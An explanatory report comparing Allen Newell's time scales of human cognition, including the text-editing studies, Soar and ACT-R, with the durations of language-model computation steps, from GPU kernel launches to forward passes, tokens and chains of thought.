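# Newell's time scales of cognition applied to AI computation

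## Newell's table of time scales and the steps of an AI system's work

Newell's time scales of cognition are a table that sorts human action by duration, from events inside a nerve cell that last a ten-thousandth of a second to projects that last months. Allen Newell, an American computer scientist and psychologist, published it in his book *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990). In the table, the smallest act of choice, called the deliberate act, takes about a tenth of a second. The steps of an AI system's work also vary in length, from microseconds to hours, so one can compare them with Newell's rows and ask at which of them, if any, the system deliberates. Newell, who died in 1992, long before such systems existed, applied the table only to people.

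Newell had worked on artificial intelligence "from its first stirrings", as his collaborator Herbert Simon wrote in a memoir (Simon (1997), in *Allen Newell*). In the 1950s, Newell, Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw wrote the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems in symbolic logic, and then the General Problem Solver, which tackled puzzles by comparing the current state with the goal and looking for a step that would reduce the difference. According to the obituary *Allen Newell 1927 1992*, he was the first president of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, and his book grew out of the William James Lectures that he gave to Harvard's psychologists in 1987.

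The book both criticized psychology and made a proposal. In *Précis of Unified theories of cognition*, Newell (1992) wrote that cognitive science had accumulated a huge number of reliable findings and many small theories, each explaining a mechanism or two. Nobody had put them together. Yet the same person reacts to a light, types a letter, learns a skill and solves a logic puzzle. Gunzelmann's *Unified Theories of Cognition*, a look back at the book after 25 years, quotes Newell as saying, "It is one mind that minds them all." Newell wanted a single theory for all of it and offered Soar as an example, without claiming it was the only candidate. Soar is a cognitive architecture, meaning software that models the parts of the mind that stay the same whatever the task.

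A theory with that reach has to deal with events of very different durations, and the table puts them in order. The table also helps narrow down how the brain could work. Lecture notes for a Bowdoin College course on *Unified Theories of Cognition* explain that the speed of neurons, together with the speed at which people recognise objects, rules out many procedures that a brain might otherwise follow. If a neural circuit takes about 10 milliseconds, as in the table, a half-second response leaves time for about fifty circuit steps in sequence, too few for any procedure that needs thousands. The constraint loosens over longer periods, and a person who has an hour can do a task in many ways.

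### The rows

*Spanning seven orders of magnitude* (Anderson, 2002) and *From Neurons to Culture* (West and Shaeen, 2022) reproduce Newell's table, shown below from the shortest duration to the longest.

| Scale (seconds) | Duration | System | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 100 microseconds | Organelle | Biological |
| 10⁻³ | 1 millisecond | Neuron | Biological |
| 10⁻² | 10 milliseconds | Neural circuit | Biological |
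| 10⁻¹ | 100 milliseconds | Deliberate act | Cognitive |
| 10⁰ | 1 second | Operations | Cognitive |
| 10¹ | 10 seconds | Unit task | Cognitive |
| 10² | minutes | Task | Rational |
| 10³ | 10 minutes | Task | Rational |
| 10⁴ | hours | Task | Rational |
| 10⁵ | days | (no entry) | Social |
| 10⁶ | weeks | (no entry) | Social |
| 10⁷ | months | (no entry) | Social |

The time scale in each row is ten times as long as the one before it, so each band of three rows is about a thousand times as long as the last. The figures are rough orders of magnitude: 10⁴ seconds is a little under three hours, and 10⁷ is nearly four months. An organelle is a working part inside a cell, a neural circuit is a group of neurons that act together, and a unit task is a piece of work that a person treats as one job. The system column has the same word in all three rows of the rational band and is blank for the social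 band.

### System levels and bands

The rows stand for system levels. A system level is a layer of organisation that gets its parts from the layer below and whose behaviour one can largely describe in its own terms. West and Shaeen note that Newell liked to explain the idea with computers, because engineers designed the levels deliberately. Hardware runs an operating system, the operating system runs applications, and application programmers need to know nothing about circuit design. In nature, molecules make up organelles, organelles make up neurons, and neurons make up circuits. *The Knowledge Level*, a later philosophical commentary on Newell, stresses that each level gives a different description of the same whole system, rather than of one region of it.

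Levels differ in how strongly the levels below affect them. Newell called the most isolated kind "state determined", meaning that the present state at that level is enough to predict what happens next there. A working computer program comes close to this, though a failed memory chip can still disrupt it. Newell thought that lower levels could also influence higher ones without any error, and West and Shaeen describe most levels in nature as less isolated in this way. They leave open the empirical question of how much lower levels can influence a level before it stops being useful.

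A band is a group of neighbouring levels that one kind of theory describes. West and Shaeen explain the difference between levels and bands with Lego. Bricks make shapes, and shapes make larger shapes. Each step up is a new level, but the description is still about shapes. If someone assembled the shapes into a working computer, a description of their arrangement would still be true, but it would not explain what the computer is calculating. That requires the vocabulary of information processing, and the need for a new vocabulary marks the start of a new band. West and Shaeen add that the word "band" never caught on, and people say "cognitive level" when they mean the cognitive band. The terms are worth keeping separate because new bands are rarer than new levels.

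The vocabulary of the biological band is that of neuroscience. At about a tenth of a second, it changes to symbols, memory and operations. Newell used "symbol" loosely, and his one criterion was distal access, which means that one part of the system can fetch or send information held in another part, in a form that allows further processing where it arrives. Above the unit task, the vocabulary changes to goals and knowledge. Newell called this kind of description the knowledge level. Its one law is that an agent who knows that an action will lead to one of its goals will choose that action. For example, we can predict that a colleague will leave a meeting at ten to five if we know that she wants to be home by six and has read the train timetable, without knowing how her brain stores the timetable.

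Newell put this change above ten seconds because the effects of the underlying machinery on behavior fade with time. A system with longer to work can apply more of what it knows to the problem, until "the solutions it finds will reflect whatever knowledge it has", in a passage that Anderson quotes. Newell was less sure about the social band. He questioned whether a group could count as a single body of knowledge with its own goals, and suspected that it would be limited because people exchange far less information by talking than moves within one brain. According to West and Shaeen, he regarded the whole framework as speculative.

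Anderson, a psychologist at the same university as Newell, accepted the bands but doubted that the upper ones are as independent of the lower as Newell thought. His group built computer tutors for algebra, geometry and programming that followed a student's work in steps of about ten seconds, one rule at a time. Students learned more slowly when the same feedback came at a coarser grain. Since a school course takes about 100 hours, events in the cognitive band were affecting an outcome in the social one. Anderson could cite only a few cases in which attention to detail at the ten-millisecond level had improved learning. His objection is limited because the tutors bear on how a person acquired knowledge, while Newell's claim was about what one must know to explain how the person goes about a task now.

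### One person correcting a page

Newell's table has no worked example, but he had already helped to time a task that can serve as one. In the 1970s he consulted for a small group at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto that studied how people use text editors, then a new kind of program. *Studies in the Psychology of Computer Text Editing Systems* (Card, 1978) describes a person sitting at a terminal with a marked-up printout to one side. The first mark shows that "great" was mistyped as "geart".

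In *The Psychology of Human-Computer Interaction*, Card, Moran and Newell (1983) gave practised users an eleven-page memo with 73 such corrections, most of them a few characters long. The users read a correction, made it and checked it before turning to the next. The researchers called each of these pieces of work a unit task. The user decides where one unit task ends and the next begins. Anderson remarks that students solving an equation tend to divide the work in the same way, one rewriting of the equation at a time.

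To find out how long a unit task takes, the group recorded every keystroke of two secretaries and two computer scientists and filmed their faces to see where they were looking. A correction took 13.2 seconds on average. Looking at the manuscript and reading the next mark took about 1.7 seconds, getting the editor to the right line took a little over 3, typing the more common of the two commands for changing text took about 5, and checking the result took 0.8. These averages exclude the nearly one-third of corrections in which the user made a slip and had to undo something. The four users also differed a good deal, and the fastest averaged about 9 seconds. "Ten seconds" is still a fair label for the row.

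Below this middle row, a glance at the manuscript or a check of the screen belongs with the operations of about a second. Single keystrokes are one row further down. They took these users between 0.12 and 0.30 seconds each, and Anderson counts key presses and shifts of attention across the screen as Newell's deliberate acts. A quick choice of method would belong in the same row. To reach the next correction, a user of this editor could step down line by line or search for a string of characters. Most stepped when the line was close and did something else when it was further off. With two to four simple rules for each person, Card and colleagues could account for about 90% of these choices. An act this short is deliberate in Newell's sense only if the person draws on stored knowledge before committing to one course. The rows below that contain the circuits in the visual system that respond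 to the shapes of letters, the single neurons in those circuits and the organelles inside the neurons.

On a longer time scale, a page of the memo took about a minute and a half to correct, at six to seven corrections of 13.2 seconds each. This falls in the minutes row of Newell's table. The whole memo took about 20 minutes, and a long report could take a morning. Over these spans, an observer can predict most of what the user will do from the marks on the paper and her goal of getting through them. Colleagues then read the memo and send back objections, and months later it may change how an office works. Behaviour at this scale involves several people.

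### How a language model does the same work

Suppose that a language model receives the same page, with an instruction to correct it. A language model, such as those behind the chat assistants ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that computes what is likely to come next in a text. It processes text in tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes parts of words. "Great" is probably one token, while a misspelling like "geart" may be split into two. The model's context is all the text available to it at a given moment, which here consists of the instruction, the page and whatever the model has written so far.

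The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, dozens of them in a large model. A layer typically has two steps. The first, attention, computes how relevant every earlier token is to each token and mixes in information from the relevant ones in proportion. The second transforms each token's list separately. Training on a very large amount of text sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine these computations. A training program repeatedly adjusts the weights to raise the probability the model gives to the token that actually came next. The weights normally stay fixed once the model is in use.

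After the last layer the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score *s*, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of token *i* = exp(*sᵢ*) / (sum of exp(*sⱼ*) over all tokens *j*)

A forward pass is one run of the input through all the layers, from the context to these probabilities. Suppose the original page contains "a geart deal" and the model has written its corrected version as far as "a". Attention can draw on the matching place in the original, the instruction to correct, and the surrounding sentence, and after the last layer "great" should have a probability close to one. The surrounding software then picks a token, either the most likely one or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, and adds it to the context for the next forward pass. In the simplest arrangement, each pass yields one token, so a page of several hundred words takes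 several hundred passes in sequence. The first pass processes the whole context. Later passes process only the newest token, because the system keeps the intermediate results for the earlier ones.

Models usually run on graphics processors, chips that do many simple calculations in parallel. The hardware's unit of work is the kernel, a single program launched on the chip, for example to multiply two large tables of numbers. A layer takes several kernels, and a forward pass may take hundreds or thousands. The calculations within a kernel run largely in parallel, but a layer cannot start on a token until the layer below has finished with it.

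The next two units above the token are the chain of thought and the agent episode. A chain of thought is intermediate text that many models produce before they answer. For our page, the model might list the suspicious words, consider whether an odd spelling is a proper name, and choose a correction for each. This text goes into the context, so later passes can use what earlier ones produced. It can run from a few dozen tokens to many thousands. In an agent episode, the model also writes commands, such as opening a file, replacing a word or running a spelling checker. Software carries out each command and adds the result to the context, which the model uses to write the next command. This cycle repeats until the task ends, which may be hours later.

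These steps are nested much as Newell's levels are. An agent episode contains chains of thought, a chain of thought consists of tokens, each token needs a forward pass, and a forward pass is a long series of kernels. Nesting is enough to make them levels, but a band in Newell's sense also requires a new kind of theory. Newell held that the smallest step in which people bring stored knowledge to bear before committing to a course takes about a tenth of a second. Does any step of an AI system play that part?

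## What makes an act deliberate, and why Newell put it at a tenth of a second

Newell arrived at a tenth of a second mostly by deduction, working out where a choice could fit between the speed of neurons and the speed of ordinary human responses. Some of his reasons depend on human biology, while others would hold for any system that makes choices.

### From neurons to choices

In Newell's table, a neuron takes about 1 millisecond and a neural circuit about 10 milliseconds, and people can't speed up either one by trying harder. The circuit takes longer because signals pass among its neurons several times before it settles on a response.

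Newell expected a similar slowdown at every level. A level is worth distinguishing only if the whole can do something that its parts cannot do separately. The parts have to interact to do this, and each round of interaction takes time. Allowing roughly ten rounds makes each level about ten times slower than the one below it.

The other fixed point is behaviour. Within about a second, people can answer "What is three plus four?" or find the right button and press it. Some of that second goes on movement. Ludwig (2005), in *Psychologically Inspired Symbolic Cognitive Architectures*, quotes Fitts's law, a formula for the time a hand takes to reach a target:

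time = 100 ms × log₂(*D*/*S* + 0.5)

Here *D* is the distance to the target and *S* is its size. By this formula, reaching a 2-centimetre button 16 centimetres away takes about 310 milliseconds. Even if the whole second went to thinking, there would be time for only a hundred circuit steps in sequence.

A finished response takes about a hundred times as long as an event in a circuit. If each level takes ten times as long as the one below, exactly one level fits between them, and an event at that level takes about 100 milliseconds. The finished response already reflects choices, such as which button to press, so Newell placed the smallest choice at the level in between.

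Newell thought 10 milliseconds was enough time for a single circuit to reach one piece of stored information, but a choice also requires using that information. Ludwig gives the example of remembering your dog's name. Retrieving the name from long-term memory and using it to decide that the answer is "Baxter" takes around 100 milliseconds, not counting the time to say it.

Fetching knowledge is hard to avoid. Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird (1989) pointed out in *Symbolic architectures for cognition* that the place where processing happens cannot hold everything a person knows, so knowledge has to come from elsewhere. A system also can't always gather the relevant knowledge beforehand, because it would have to do the computation first to know exactly which knowledge the computation needs.

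The estimate of 100 milliseconds holds up fairly well if the inputs change. With one level between circuit and response, that level's duration is the geometric mean of theirs, √(10 ms × 1,000 ms) = 100 ms. If circuits took 5 milliseconds, the estimate would be about 70, and if simple responses took two seconds, it would be about 140. The assumption of a single level is less secure. If each level took only four or five times as long as the one below, two levels would fit in the gap, at roughly 50 and 200 milliseconds, and we could not tell from the arithmetic alone which of them is the level of choice.

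Newell and colleagues also explained why a mind cannot simply take longer. Opportunities and threats come and go at their own pace. Since the speed of neural circuits is fixed, computing some things faster means computing others more slowly. A mind therefore needs ways to reach a usable answer in limited time, and to drop what it is doing when something urgent comes up.

Only the numbers in this derivation are specific to the brain. A system built from faster parts would still have to fetch knowledge and apply it before choosing, but its smallest choice could take much less than a tenth of a second.

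### The hundred-step argument

The computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard, whom Newell cites in his précis, had already counted steps in this way in 1982. They observed that neurons need a few milliseconds per step, while people recognise a picture in a few hundred milliseconds, so recognition can take only about a hundred steps in sequence. The AI programs of the day needed millions. Feldman and Ballard concluded that the brain must do many things at once, and they used this to argue for connectionist models, which are networks of simple units that store knowledge in the strengths of their connections.

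Both arguments arrive at about a hundred steps, but Feldman and Ballard counted the steps of single neurons over a few hundred milliseconds, while Newell counted the steps of circuits over a second. Newell also drew a different lesson. He believed the mind manipulates symbols much as a computer program does, and he used the number to work out how soon above the circuits the symbol system must appear.

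In his lecture notes, the philosopher Ron Mallon raises two objections to the hundred-step argument. The first is that a step can be any size. Pressing "print" is one step for you, but the computer has to print the first letter, then the second, and so on. The second is that a program that manipulates symbols can also do many things in parallel, so a limit on sequential steps does not rule out symbol manipulation.

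Newell's version partly avoids the first objection because he ties the step to a physical component with a known speed. It is still unclear how much a circuit can do in its 10 milliseconds, since thousands of neurons may be working at the same time. The hundred steps therefore limit the length of a chain of operations in which each depends on the one before, but they put almost no limit on the total amount of work. Newell could accept the second objection, since his own program, Soar, applies many rules in parallel.

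### Automatic and controlled behaviour

People do many things in a few hundred milliseconds that do not feel like choices. Psychologists distinguish automatic behaviour, which is fast and needs little attention, from controlled behaviour, which is slower and takes effort. Habitual sequences of action, such as tying a shoelace, are largely automatic. A person needs attention to change a plan, do something new or stop a habit from taking over.

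Newell and colleagues cite experiments that Walter Schneider and Richard Shiffrin published in 1977, in which people searched displays of characters for targets they had memorised. When the same characters always served as targets, long practice made the search fast, and adding characters to the display barely slowed it. The search stayed slow when a character could be a target on one trial and a distraction on the next, and every extra character added time.

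These results fit Newell's table well. If a task allows the same response every time, practice can build a direct route from what the person sees to what she does. If the right response keeps changing, she has to apply the current instructions to each item, which takes longer. For Newell, the deliberate act was the smallest unit of this second kind of work. Newell and colleagues also saw a practical reason to study very fast responses, which leave people too little time to draw on much knowledge or strategy and so make the fixed machinery of the mind easier to see.

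### How Soar and ACT-R choose

Soar gives a precise account of what could happen during a deliberate act. According to *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022), its designers developed it in the early 1980s to work on many kinds of task with many methods. Soar treats every task as a search through a problem space, which consists of possible states and the actions, called operators, that turn one state into another. The program repeatedly chooses and applies an operator until it reaches the goal.

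The person correcting a marked-up memo in the previous section has her next correction three lines down, and she can step there line by line or search for a string of characters. In Soar, the choice takes one decision cycle. First, all the if-then rules that match the situation apply in parallel and add their knowledge to working memory. One rule might propose stepping, another might propose a search, and a third might add that stepping is better when the target is close. These additions can make further rules match, so the process continues until no rule has anything to add. Then a fixed procedure selects an operator based on the proposals and preferences. Newell matched one round of rules to the 10-millisecond row of his table and the whole decision cycle to the 100-millisecond row.

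Sometimes the gathered knowledge does not settle which operator to choose, for example because no rule proposes one or because two proposals tie. Soar calls this an impasse and makes resolving it a new goal, with its own states and operators. According to Taatgen and Anderson's *Constraints in Cognitive architectures*, the subgoal passes its result back to the main goal, and Soar then stores a new rule so that the same impasse does not occur again. If the user had to work out which method was quicker, she would know the answer the next time.

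Anderson's architecture, ACT-R, handles the choice differently. It applies one rule at a time, about every 50 milliseconds. When several rules match, it takes the one with the highest utility, a number that reflects how well the rule has worked in the past. Versions from the 1990s calculated it like this:

utility = *P* × *G* − *C*

*P* is the probability that the rule leads to success, *G* is how much the goal is worth, measured in time, and *C* is the expected cost in time. Suppose that reaching the next correction is worth 20 seconds. Stepping succeeds 95% of the time and costs 2 seconds when the line is close, so its utility is 17. Searching succeeds 98% of the time and costs 5 seconds, which gives 14.6. ACT-R steps. If the line is far away and stepping would cost 15 seconds, its utility drops to 4, and ACT-R searches. (These numbers are invented for illustration.)

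Taatgen and Anderson trace the difference to two ideas of rationality. In Soar, a rational system uses all the knowledge it has. In ACT-R, it can ignore knowledge when the benefit of using it wouldn't justify the effort. ACT-R therefore makes a simpler choice, comparing options by a single stored number for each, while Soar searches for reasons to prefer one.

A third architecture, EPIC, also runs on a 50-millisecond cycle but has no such choice. Every rule that matches takes effect, and the person who writes the rules must prevent conflicts. A regular cycle of a suitable duration is therefore not enough to show that a system deliberates in Newell's sense.

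Newell's rows are orders of magnitude, so the difference between 50 and 100 milliseconds matters little. What one counts as part of the act matters more. In ACT-R, remembering a fact requires one rule to request it and another to use it, and the recall in between can take hundreds of milliseconds. On that account, remembering the dog's name might take 300 milliseconds rather than 100. A tenth of a second is a reasonable label for a range that runs from about 50 milliseconds to a few hundred.

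### Where the 50 milliseconds might come from

Designers of cognitive architectures originally set the 50-millisecond cycle because it matched how quickly people perform tasks. In *Spiking Neurons and Central Executive Control*, Stewart and Eliasmith tried to derive it from the properties of neurons.

They simulated a group of 2,000 neurons whose combined activity represented the current state, and groups of 20 neurons that each acted as one rule. The task was to cycle through five states, with the first rule group changing A to B, the next changing B to C, and so on back to A. A rule group became active when the current state resembled its pattern, and its connections back to the main group then pushed that group's activity towards the next state.

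The simplest version took 27.5 milliseconds per change, and using ten times as many neurons made it less than 2 milliseconds faster. It also failed with a cycle of three states, because the simulated neurons drifted into representing all three at once. Stewart and Eliasmith therefore made the rule groups inhibit each other, so that one could suppress the rest. This fixed the cycle, but the network still stopped representing the situation whenever no rule applied. In the final version, the main group also had connections to itself that maintained its activity. That version took 46.6 milliseconds per change, close to the standard figure.

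The network's speed depends mainly on how long a signal lasts at the connections between neurons. Stewart and Eliasmith used about 10 milliseconds, which is typical of the main type of connection in the basal ganglia, where many researchers think the brain selects actions. Longer-lasting signals slow the network down, and at some types of connection they last 50 to 150 milliseconds.

This is decent evidence that a step of about 50 milliseconds is natural for neurons that must pick one rule and remember the situation. It is weaker evidence about choice, because only one rule was right for each state and the network never had to choose between two good options. Stewart and Eliasmith also knew the figure they hoped to explain, and they calculated the connection strengths instead of having the network learn them. They did not claim to have a complete model of the basal ganglia.

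### Cooper and Shallice's criticism

In *Soar and the case for unified theories of cognition* (1995), Richard Cooper and Tim Shallice criticised both Newell's general case and his example, Soar. They argued that Newell had not overcome the problems that defeated the grand theories of psychology in the 1930s, which also tried to cover most of behaviour. They also argued that he had not dealt with what they called irrelevant specification. A running program must specify thousands of details, many of which have nothing to do with the theory, so if its behaviour matches a person's, it is hard to know which details produced the match. Cooper and Shallice also judged Soar to be poorly specified as a psychological theory and concluded that it failed under empirical testing.

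Newell was no longer alive to respond, but supporters carried on his programme, and Gunzelmann's retrospective still recommended the book as a guide for the field two decades after the criticism. Soar's developers have since added reinforcement learning, separate memories for facts and for past events, and a system for spatial and visual information. These additions make Soar more capable, but they do not address the criticism of irrelevant specification and may strengthen it. Taatgen and Anderson note that the more mechanisms an architecture has, the more likely it is that several models will fit the same data. They prefer models that have few adjustable settings, make predictions in advance and learn the task for themselves.

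Newell derived the tenth of a second for a deliberate act from the speed of neurons and the speed of human responses, so his derivation would still hold if Soar were wrong. His more specific claim, that people complete one Soar decision cycle in that time, depends on Soar being right as a theory of people and deserves much less confidence.

### Preparation and deliberation

Soar stores a rule after each impasse, which is an example of a more general trade-off that Newell described between preparation and deliberation. A system can prepare by storing the answer, or something close to it, in memory, or it can deliberate by working the answer out when the question comes up. Two systems can perform equally well, one by storing more and the other by computing more.

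Newell noticed that between 4,000 and 5,000 different legal moves can arise in chess, as Laird and Rosenbloom (1992) recount in *In Pursuit of Mind*. In 1958, computers could not store them all, so a chess program had to work out the legal moves afresh in each position. Some twenty years later, designers put all these moves into hardware, which tested them against the current position at the same time. The program could then deliberate less about which moves were legal and spend its time on which were good.

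The best mixture depends on how often a question comes up. Taatgen and Anderson describe a model of how people learn the past tense of English verbs. The model stored irregular forms such as "went" for common verbs, because it used them so often that quick access was worth the effort of storage. For rare verbs, storing an exception was not worth the effort, so the model applied the regular rule and added "-ed".

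In people, practice shifts the balance towards preparation. Newell and Rosenbloom found that the time to do a repeated task falls in much the same way for almost any task:

time on trial *n* = time on trial 1 × *n*^(−α)

Ludwig gives α as about 0.4. A task that takes 10 seconds at first would then take about 4 seconds on the tenth attempt, 1.6 on the hundredth and 0.6 on the thousandth. Practice has moved it from the unit-task row of Newell's table to the operations row or a little below it. We therefore cannot tell from a duration whether a person deliberated unless we also know how much she had prepared. The same is true of AI systems, where researchers have measured the trade-off between preparation and deliberation directly.

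### Two senses of "deliberate"

An act is deliberate in Newell's sense if the person's stored knowledge comes into play before she commits herself, whether or not she notices. It doesn't require deliberation in the ordinary sense, which means weighing reasons with the possibility of changing one's mind, as a jury does for hours or someone with two job offers may do for a week. Newell and colleagues listed self-awareness as a separate requirement on the human mind and admitted that its function was unclear.

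The two senses also belong to different parts of the table. Five minutes spent weighing reasons would fall in the rational band and could contain 3,000 acts of a tenth of a second each. Someone who claims that an AI system deliberates might mean either sense, and evidence for one does not establish the other.

Both senses suggest questions we can ask of any system, whatever it is made of. The four tests that follow are this report's own, and nobody has validated them.

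The access test comes directly from Newell's sense of "deliberate." An act passes if it depends on distal access, that is, on knowledge held elsewhere in the system. Changing that knowledge should be able to change the act.

The access test is too easy to pass on its own. A chess program that plays its first ten moves from a stored list fetches knowledge each time, but it doesn't choose between moves. The comparison test therefore requires that the system had at least two options and that their merits affected which one it took.

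In the ordinary sense, a deliberate act is also one that the system could have thought about further. A system passes this continuation test only if it can spend more time on a hard case than on an easy one, or withdraw a provisional choice. A process that always stops after the same number of steps does not pass, however sophisticated those steps are.

Finally, the reuse test is whether later steps can use the result. Someone who rules out one job offer on Monday does not have to consider it again on Tuesday. Soar reuses results in the same way when a subgoal passes its answer back to the main goal. Without reuse, a system could make many good choices but could not base one on another.

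### A reflex and two chess moves

| Test | Knee-jerk reflex | Practised chess move | Hard chess move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | No | Yes | Yes |
| Comparison | No | Sometimes | Yes |
| Continuation | No | Yes, but seldom needed | Yes |
| Reuse | No | Yes | Yes |

When a doctor taps the tendon below the kneecap, a signal runs to the spinal cord and back to the thigh muscle, and the leg kicks after about 50 milliseconds. The reflex doesn't use the patient's memory or involve a choice between kicking and keeping the leg still, and more time would not improve the kick. The patient feels and remembers the tap, but that information reaches the brain by another route, and the reflex itself passes nothing on. The reflex lasts about as long as one ACT-R cycle and fails all four tests for a deliberate act.

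For the practised move, suppose an opponent captures an experienced chess player's knight, and she takes back with a pawn in about a second. The position reminds her of many earlier ones, so she passes the access test, and she can plan her next moves around the new pawn. It is less clear whether she compared options, because only one reply may have occurred to her, though in another position two familiar replies might compete. She could also have stopped to think, at least until she deliberately touched the pawn, when tournament rules required her to move it. The practised move is therefore a deliberate act in Newell's sense but only a borderline case in the ordinary sense.

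The hard move comes later, when she spends ten minutes considering whether to give up a rook for an attack. This choice clearly passes all four tests. She finds three candidate moves, follows each one several moves ahead, rejects the first, and returns to it after noticing a better defence against the second. Her early judgments help her evaluate the positions she reaches later.

Ten minutes is long enough for about 6,000 acts of a tenth of a second, and results for single acts would look different from results for the whole period. In one act she might recognise a threat and choose to examine it before another. She retrieves knowledge and may compare two options, but the act ends too soon for her to reconsider anything, so she can revise the choice only in a later act. A sequence of acts lets her keep reasoning, but only if each act can use the results of earlier ones.

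## How long each step of AI computation takes

The chess player can perform at most about 6,000 acts in her ten minutes, but a language model's pace depends on the model and the hardware it runs on. In the same time, a model with 70 billion weights could generate at most about 29,000 tokens on one widely used chip and about 190,000 on a faster chip from 2026.

### Kernels, layers and forward passes

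The shortest step is the kernel, which the computer's main processor (CPU) launches on a graphics processor. A launch takes time even if the kernel does nothing. Vellaisamy, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing and Optimizing LLM Inference Workloads on CPU-GPU Coupled Architectures*, launched empty kernels on three systems with NVIDIA data-centre chips. The launch took 2.3 to 2.8 microseconds, and the empty kernel then ran for 1.2 to 1.4 microseconds. Vellaisamy, Tripathi and colleagues (2026), in *TaxBreak*, used a different method and measured a minimum launch time of about 4.7 microseconds on NVIDIA's H100 chip.

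Kernels that do useful work take longer. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, timed the attention step for a model with 8 billion weights at 36 microseconds per layer on an H100. By Chen's count, a layer in models of this size runs about ten kernels in sequence. Qwen-2.5-7B, one of these models, has 28 layers, and its forward pass took 14.8 milliseconds, or about half a millisecond per layer.

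Adding up the times of the steps predicts the total time quite well. The simulator in *KernelSight-LM* (2026) adds up the kernel times in a layer, multiplies by the number of layers, and adds the input and output steps and any CPU work that does not overlap with the chip's. With measured times, this formula came within about 2% of the delays in real serving software.

Newell's rule of thumb is that each level takes about ten times as long as the one below it. A layer happens to fit this rule because it has ten kernels. A forward pass doesn't fit because it can contain 28 layers or 80, and a token doesn't fit because, in the simplest arrangement, it takes no longer than the forward pass that produces it.

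The model's design also affects the number of kernels and the time per token. Vellaisamy and colleagues traced about 850 kernels per pass in a small "dense" model, which uses all its weights for every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each token and has to compute which ones. One such model, OLMoE, launched about 9,300 kernels per token in one test. It took about 216 milliseconds per token when serving a single request, eleven times as long as the dense model. Chen estimated only about 283 kernels per pass for Qwen, so the count evidently depends a lot on the software too.

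### The time one token takes

Graphics processors calculate much faster than they can fetch the numbers to calculate with. A large model's weights fill tens of gigabytes, while a typical processor has only about 100 megabytes of memory on the chip itself, according to *WaferLLM* (2025). The weights therefore sit in separate memory beside the processor. To generate a token, the processor reads them all in, uses them once, and then has to read them again for the next token. The arithmetic units spend much of this time idle, as the review *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains. This gives a lower limit for a dense model that serves one request:

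time per token ≥ bytes of weights read ÷ memory bandwidth

Bandwidth is the amount of data that the memory can deliver per second. For the H100, NVIDIA lists 3.35 terabytes per second for the version that sits on a server board and 2 for the plug-in card. Suppose that the model has 70 billion weights of one byte each, in 80 layers. On the faster version:

70 GB ÷ 3,350 GB per second = 0.0209 seconds, or about 21 milliseconds

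The plug-in card would need 35 milliseconds. *A Task Decomposition and Planning Framework for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) assumes two bytes per weight in its version of the formula, which would double the time and make the model too large for one H100.

NVIDIA's 2026 chip, Rubin, has a bandwidth of 22 terabytes per second, according to the technology site Wccftech. The table gives the lower limits on generation time for both chips. The limits for longer texts are the limit for one token multiplied by the number of tokens. This is reasonable because generation time grew almost linearly with the number of tokens in the experiments in *Don't Wait to Reply* (2026).

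| Step | H100 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | 0.26 ms | 0.04 ms |
| One forward pass, giving one token | 21 ms | 3.2 ms |
| A sentence of 30 tokens | 0.6 s | 0.1 s |
| A rewritten page of 700 tokens | 15 s | 2.2 s |
| A chain of thought of 5,000 tokens | 105 s | 16 s |

The person correcting the memo needed about a minute and a half per page.

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the number of weights in their current models, so the same calculation for those models would be guesswork. DeepSeek-V3, an older mixture-of-experts model, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token, as Vellaisamy and colleagues note. At one byte per weight, reading those 37 billion weights from Rubin's memory would take about 1.7 milliseconds. Storing the whole model would require at least three such chips, and sending data between them would add to that time.

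Real systems are slower than the formula allows. Chen timed three models on four chips. Qwen ran at 81% of the formula's limit on the L4, which has slow memory, but at only 27% on the H100. *LLMs or Naive Bayes?* (2026) gives 63% for a model with 1.5 billion weights on an older consumer card.

Chen attributes the gap on the H100 to the time the CPU spends launching kernels. To test this, Chen recorded the sequence of kernels once and replayed it as a unit, so that the CPU no longer launched them one by one. The pass got 26% faster on the H100, dropping from 14.8 to 11.8 milliseconds, but only 3% faster on the L4. This is good evidence that launching matters more on fast chips. However, the formula's limit for this model on the H100 is 4.6 milliseconds, so the replay removed only about 3 of the 10 milliseconds above that limit, and something else accounts for most of the gap.

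We can use Chen's results to roughly correct the H100 column. If each of the 80 layers lost as much time as each of Qwen's did, a token would take 40 to 50 milliseconds instead of 21. Serving companies probably do better with specialised software. Either way, the error is about a factor of two, which is small compared with the factor of ten between Newell's rows. The Rubin column may be further off. At 4.7 microseconds each, 800 kernel launches would take 3.8 milliseconds if none overlapped, which is longer than it takes to read the weights.

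Each token also takes longer to generate as the text grows, because each pass reads the stored results for all the earlier tokens. Chen's figures for one model imply about 4 kilobytes per layer for each earlier token. With 80 such layers, 10,000 tokens of context would add about 3 gigabytes to read for each new token, which would take about 1 millisecond on the H100. At very long contexts, the stored results can take up at least as much memory as the weights, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*.

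### Reading, batching and drafting

The first forward pass, which engineers call prefill, processes the whole prompt. One reading of the weights then serves hundreds of tokens, so the limit is usually the speed of calculation instead of the memory. *A Task Decomposition and Planning Framework for Efficient LLM Inference* gives an approximation for a single request:

time to read the prompt ≈ 2 × tokens in the prompt × weights ÷ calculations per second

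For each token it reads, a model does about two calculations per weight, one multiplication and one addition. If an H100 manages 2,000 trillion calculations per second, about half the peak NVIDIA lists for 8-bit numbers, a model with 70 billion weights could read a 700-token page in about 50 milliseconds. The people in Card, Moran and Newell's study took 1.7 seconds just to look at the manuscript and read the next mark.

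Measurements also show that models read tokens much faster than they write them. Vellaisamy and colleagues found that a model with about a billion weights, running on an H100, read a 512-token prompt in 22 milliseconds, or 0.04 milliseconds per token. It then took 188 milliseconds to generate ten tokens, or 19 milliseconds per token. Very long prompts take longer per token to read, because attention compares each token with all the earlier ones. A prompt 16 times as long took 27 times as long to read.

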